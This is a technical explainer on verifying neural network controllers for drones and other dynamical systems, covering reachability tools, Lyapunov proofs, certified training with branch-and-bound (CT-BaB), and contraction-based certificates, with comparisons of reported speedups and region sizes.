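Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the ξ's, so they can describe curved sets. Suppose x₁ = ξ and x₂ = ξ². The true set is a piece of a parabola. A polynomial zonotope stores it exactly, including the dependence of both variables on the same ξ, so it gives x₂ − x₁² = 0, while a box gives only a range from −1 to 1. However, the number of possible terms rises quickly with dimension, from 35 for a degree-three polynomial in four variables to 455 in twelve.

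CORA produced the smallest final set on six of the 12 competition tasks, while CLIPPER did so on two. CORA was also faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and on two navigation tasks, where the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping in CLIPPER's boxes is the likely reason. But CORA returned no result on the attitude or airplane tasks, which they attribute to computation that grows with the number of states and the size of the network.

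Another option is to bound the states along other directions as well as the axes, which encloses them in a polyhedron. Entesari and Fazlyab do this in their quadrotor test. In the rotation example, adding the two diagonals to the two axes eliminates the wrapping, because a 45-degree turn maps these four directions onto each other. In 12 dimensions, adding the diagonals for every pair of variables would raise the number of directions from 12 to 144.

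### Why more states can be easier here

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) bounds the motion of the largest system, six quadrotors connected by spring-like forces, with 72 states in total. Over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, the position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range found with 100,000 samples, and the running time was close to that for a single quadrotor. However, the starting uncertainty was only 0.05 in each position and velocity.

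This is consistent with Li and colleagues' failure to verify a Lyapunov certificate for a 12-state quadrotor, because an enclosure establishes much less than a Lyapunov certificate would. Their certificate had to decrease throughout a large region, and at some states it didn't. An enclosure doesn't require any function to decrease, and it covers only two seconds for the swarm and the airplane, while a Lyapunov proof has no time limit.

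The starting sets are also far smaller than the regions in Lyapunov proofs. The starting box in FABRIC's attitude test fills about two billionths of the operating domain, while Li and colleagues' region of attraction for the six-state planar quadrotor fills about 0.2 percent of its box, a fraction about a million times larger. This comparison is rough because the researchers chose both surrounding boxes. In both 12-state competition tasks, six of the variables also start at exactly zero, so a verifier can split the starting set in only six directions.

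Covering a large region with many small starting sets would take far too long, even for a system with few states. CLIPPER's proof for a four-state unicycle took 79 seconds for a starting box 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in heading and speed. Covering a 1-by-1 square of positions, every heading and all speeds up to 1.5 would take about 38 million such boxes. At 79 seconds each, the proof would take about 95 years.

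## Can controllers be trained so that their bounds stay tight?

Controllers can be trained so that their bounds stay tight, at least for systems with up to about ten variables. Training can minimise the verifier's own bounds, which produces controllers that take much less time to verify. For a planar quadrotor that flies on sensor readings, this cut verification time from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and enlarged the proven region. A related method certified a 10-state quadrotor model in about ten minutes of training, although it proved a weaker property than convergence from the whole region. The main risk is that training excludes states where the bounds are loose, which shrinks the region.

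### Training on counterexamples

Wu et al., Yang et al. and Li et al. used counterexample-guided training. The program searches for states that violate the Lyapunov condition, adjusts the controller and V to reduce the violations, and repeats until the search finds none. A state that satisfies the condition adds nothing to the loss.

Training a controller to keep its bounds tight usually works only from a good starting point. Earlier groups often began with a classical linear controller designed for the dynamics near the target. When Li and colleagues trained on counterexamples alone, without first preparing a starting point, every run failed on both the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor, even when the only test was whether simulated trajectories converged.

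Their own preparation uses a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function that marks out the whole region of attraction by rising from 0 at the target towards 1 at the region's true edge. They train V to approximate this function using short simulations, drawing training states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region. After this stage, every run on the two systems passed the trajectory check, but none passed a gradient search for violations. Counterexample-guided training then removed the violations that the search could find.

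However, removing violations doesn't address slack. In the earlier example with V = x², suppose training chooses the number a in the closed loop x_{t+1} = ax. At a = 0.9 the condition holds at every state except the target, so a search finds no violation and training stops. A verifier that bounds a²x² and x² separately on the cell from 0.5 to 1 still gets an upper bound of a² − 0.25 = 0.56, so it can't prove the condition.

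### Training on the bound itself

Certified training uses the verifier's upper bound as the loss. In the example, the bound a² − 0.25 falls as a falls, so gradient descent reduces a until a is below 0.5 and the proof succeeds. The same approach works for networks because linear bound propagation consists of matrix multiplications and other differentiable steps, so the program can compute how the bound changes with every weight.

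The tighter bound restricts the controller. Any a between 0 and 1 makes the system stable, but the proof requires the state to shrink by more than half at every step. Suppose the system is x_{t+1} = x + u and the motor limits u to 0.3 in either direction. At x = 1, the next state is at least 0.7, so a must be at least 0.7 and the proof cannot succeed on this cell.

Smaller cells relax the requirement. With two equal cells, a must be below 0.67, which the motor still can't achieve. With four, a must be below 0.8, so any value from 0.7 up to but not including 0.8 works. How much certified training distorts a controller therefore depends on the size of the cells used during training.

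Researchers developed certified training for image classifiers, where each bound covers only small changes to one image. A Lyapunov proof has to cover a whole box of states, and a single bound over that box is far too loose to train on.

### How CT-BaB trains and splits

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, solve this by splitting the box while they train. They call the method CT-BaB and published a revised version in 2026. It uses the discrete-time condition from Yang and colleagues, where either V falls and the next state stays in the box, or V is already at least ρ. The violation at a state x is

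g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), ReLU(V(x_{t+1}) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + e(x)},

where e(x) measures how far the next state lies outside the box. The condition holds wherever g(x) ≤ 0.

For each cell, CROWN computes an upper bound ḡ on g, using faster interval bounds for the ranges inside the networks. A ten-step gradient search also looks for the worst violation in the cell, g_search. The loss is

L = average over cells of [ReLU(ḡ + ε) + λ ReLU(g_search + ε)] + region term.

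Both λ and the margin ε are 10⁻⁴. The search term is ordinary counterexample training with a small weight, and it helps remove obvious violations early.

The region term is necessary because the program could otherwise reach a low loss by raising V above ρ almost everywhere, which leaves almost no region to prove. The program samples random states in the box. If too few have V below ρ, it adds a penalty on samples where V is too high. (The printed formula adds ρ where the description implies subtracting it.)

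For the six-state planar quadrotor, training starts with 46,336 cells. After each pass through the data, the program halves every cell whose bound is still positive, cutting along the variable that gives the lowest loss. Training ends with 29 million cells, and CROWN proves 95.6 percent of them without further splitting. α,β-CROWN then splits the rest until the proof is complete.

Shi and colleagues also give the training cells to the verifier, so it doesn't have to start again from the whole box. For their hardest system, verification took 0.8 hours with these cells and had not finished after 12 hours without them.

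Splitting during training still becomes unmanageable in high dimensions. If 29 million cells cover six variables, covering 12 variables at the same average resolution would take 29 million squared, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ cells.

### Why the reported speedups differ

The 2026 version reports that CT-BaB made verification more than 11 times faster and produced a region 164 times larger. The May 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a fivefold speedup for the "2D quadrotor" but doesn't say which version of that system it means. This figure probably comes from Shi, Hsieh and Zhang's first version, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (2024), which claims a speedup of "more than 5X".

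All the figures compare CT-BaB with controllers that Yang and colleagues trained on counterexamples:

| Planar quadrotor | Variables to split | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB | Speedup | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state known, 2024 version | 6 | 1.1 hours | 11.5 minutes | about 6 | 16 times larger |
| Exact state known, 2026 version | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | about 80 | 16 times larger |
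| Sensor readings only, 2026 version | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | about 11 | 164 times larger |

The eight variables of the sensor-based system are four true states and four estimation errors. In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume is about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The six-dimensional region is about 1.6 times as wide.

Part of the speedup comes from reusing the training cells. Without that reuse, the 49-second proof takes 144 seconds, which is still 27 times faster than the baseline.

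The table leaves out training time. When the exact state is known, CT-BaB trains for 1.5 hours and the older method for 8 minutes. Including verification, CT-BaB takes 1.51 hours and the older method 1.24. With sensor readings only, CT-BaB takes 2.8 hours in total and the older method 9. The extra training is worthwhile when verification would otherwise take many hours, or when the larger region justifies a longer total time.

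### Contraction

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, also train on certified bounds, but they prove contraction, which means that any two trajectories approach each other, whereas a Lyapunov function shows that trajectories approach one fixed target. Contraction also helps a drone follow a moving path.

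Let J be the matrix of slopes of the closed-loop dynamics f, known as the Jacobian. If two trajectories are separated by a tiny displacement δ, the displacement changes at the rate Jδ. A contraction metric is a positive definite matrix M(x) that defines the squared length of the displacement as δᵀMδ. With Ṁ for the rate at which M changes along the motion, define

H = MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM.

If vᵀHv ≤ 0 for every vector v, the length shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). If this condition holds throughout a region, the distance between any two trajectories also shrinks at least that fast, as long as both trajectories and the shortest path between them stay inside the region.

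An original calculation shows why this condition can be easier to bound than a Lyapunov condition. In the earlier coupled example, J is the constant matrix −λI + S, where S is skew-symmetric. If M is the identity, S and its transpose cancel, leaving H = −2(λ − c)I. A single cell of any size is therefore enough to prove contraction at any rate c up to λ for any n, whereas the Lyapunov proof needed smaller cells as n grew.

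The margin in H also doesn't shrink to zero at the target, so the verifier doesn't have to exclude the area around it. With a neural controller and metric, J and M vary with the state, which makes H harder to bound.

### Why the symmetric form loses dependencies

Suppose a network outputs a matrix Θ(x) and the metric is M = ΘᵀΘ. Written out, H becomes

ΘᵀΘJ + JᵀΘᵀΘ + ΘᵀΘ̇ + Θ̇ᵀΘ + 2cΘᵀΘ.

Θ appears in every term, so interval propagation suffers from dependency loss. Harapanahalli and colleagues bound a different matrix instead:

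G = Θᵀ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + cI)).

H is the sum of G and its transpose, so vᵀHv = 2vᵀGv for every v, and the two conditions are equivalent. But G has fewer repeated terms. It also adds Θ̇ to Θ(J + cI) before multiplying by Θᵀ, so a negative Θ̇ can first offset a positive ΘJ.

In their one-variable example, Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5 for H and −5 to 0 for 2G. Only the second range proves contraction, even though H and 2G are equal. The range for 2G is also exact if Θ, Θ̇ and J can vary independently.

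### Checking 2ⁿ corners

Bound propagation returns an interval for each of the n² entries of G. The verifier must show that vᵀGv ≤ 0 for every matrix within those intervals. It's enough to check the matrices with every entry at one end of its interval, but there are 2^(n²) of them, more than 10³⁰ for n = 10.

A theorem by Rohn reduces the number to 2ⁿ. Let G_c contain the midpoints of the intervals and R their radii. For every matrix G within the intervals and every vector v,

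vᵀGv ≤ vᵀG_c v + |v|ᵀR|v|,

where |v| takes the absolute value of each entry. The right side equals vᵀ(G_c + DRD)v, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the signs of v's entries. The verifier therefore needs to check only one matrix for each pattern of signs, or 1,024 for n = 10. Opposite patterns give the same matrix, so 512 would be enough.

The check adds no slack beyond the intervals. An older test replaced every off-diagonal entry with its absolute value, so it can reject a matrix that satisfies the condition even when the entries have no uncertainty. For example, a matrix whose entries are all −t, with t positive, satisfies the condition, but the older test computes a largest eigenvalue of t(n − 2). It therefore rejects the matrix for every n above 2, by a margin that grows with n.

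Each check requires computing the largest eigenvalue of one small matrix. With 100 cells and 1,024 checks per cell, that is about 100,000 eigenvalue calculations, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. Each cell would need about a million checks at n = 20 and about a billion at n = 30. Since training repeats the checks at every step, the method becomes impractical for large n even if the bounds on G stay tight.

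### A 10-state quadrotor

Harapanahalli and colleagues used this method to train a controller and a metric for a 10-state quadrotor. Both networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The verified region is a box with these ranges:

| Variables | Range |
|---|---|
| Three positions | −10 to 10 |
| Three velocities | −5 to 5 |
| Thrust per unit mass | two thirds to four thirds of its value at hover |
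| Roll and pitch | −22.5 to 22.5 degrees |
| Yaw | −90 to 90 degrees |

The loss is zero only if the corner checks prove contraction and M stays below a set limit, so reaching zero loss completes the proof. Training began with a box one hundredth as wide as the final one and enlarged it whenever the loss reached zero. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop graphics card, including 62 seconds to compile the code.

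The program divided the box into only 100 cells, ten along roll by ten along pitch. So few were enough partly because the physics is simple. The model's only nonlinear terms are products of thrust with sines and cosines of roll and pitch, and the controller directly sets the rates of change of thrust and the three angles. The 12-state model that Li and colleagues used has two more variables, and it also includes rotational inertia and gyroscopic coupling, which make it harder still.

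The verified box is not a region of attraction. The proof doesn't show that trajectories stay inside the box, and in simulations, some left and later returned. The proof also places no limits on the controller's commands.

The paper gives a simple way to find starting states from which convergence is guaranteed. The training keeps the metric M between I and 50I, so if a ball of radius r around the desired trajectory fits inside the box, every trajectory that starts within r/√50 of the desired one converges to it. For a drone hovering at the centre of the box, the limit on tilt restricts r to 0.39, so the guarantee covers starting states within 0.056 of hover. That is an error of 5.6 centimetres in position alone or 3.2 degrees in tilt alone. The true region is probably much larger, because this estimate assumes the worst metric the limits allow.

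### Does training for tight bounds shrink the region?

Training for tight interval bounds made Mao and colleagues' image classifier less accurate. Training a controller this way could similarly shrink its region of attraction.

The first version of CT-BaB provides the clearest evidence by comparing three ways of splitting the box for the six-state quadrotor. The region here is the set where V is below ρ, including any parts where the verifier could not prove the condition.

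| Splitting during training | Final cells | Volume of region | Fully verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut that reduces the loss most | 34 million | 54.39 | Yes |
| Cut along the longest edge | 20 million | 0.0095 | No |
| Fixed grid | 65 million | 0.08 | No |

With either simpler rule, the region almost disappeared. When Shi and colleagues gave the region term more weight to prevent this, training failed to converge and left many counterexamples. The fixed grid had nearly twice as many cells as the successful run, so the placement of the cells mattered more than their number.

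Even the successful run may have lost some of the region. Training aimed to keep V below ρ in 10 percent of the box, but the final region fills about 1 percent. Some of the missing states may be unrecoverable for any controller, so the bounds may not account for the whole shortfall.

However, CT-BaB produced larger regions than Yang and colleagues' counterexample-guided training in all seven cases that Shi and colleagues compared. For a pendulum with the larger torque limit, CT-BaB's region measured 505, compared with 239, and covered 88 percent of the box. CT-BaB also succeeded on PVTOL, where Wu and colleagues' method had failed after the code correction. Tight bounds and a large region are therefore compatible, at least on these systems.

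Li and colleagues got more mixed results from runs with five random seeds per system. The first version of CT-BaB produced larger average regions than the method of Yang and colleagues on both pendulum tasks and the planar quadrotor, but smaller ones on both path-tracking tasks. It succeeded in only one of five cart-pole runs.

The regions from Li and colleagues' own training were much larger, with an average volume of 6.6 million for the planar quadrotor, compared with 45 for CT-BaB in the same comparison. But for six-state systems, these regions are estimates that passed a gradient search and have not been proven. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of tight bounds, because CT-BaB trains in a fixed box with a volume of about 5,400, while Li and colleagues expand their box during training. Their average region is about 1,200 times larger than CT-BaB's entire box.

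The cart-pole allows a better comparison because both methods completed formal proofs. CT-BaB's region has a volume of 1.35 and took 2.7 seconds to verify. Li and colleagues' regions average 306 in volume, and their proof took 21 hours. Part of the difference in volume again comes from the box, since CT-BaB's box has a volume of only 16. Li and colleagues also proved the harder continuous-time condition.

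None of these papers reports running CT-BaB in an expanding box or starting it from one of Li and colleagues' trained controllers. Either test would show how much the region has to shrink for verification to be faster.
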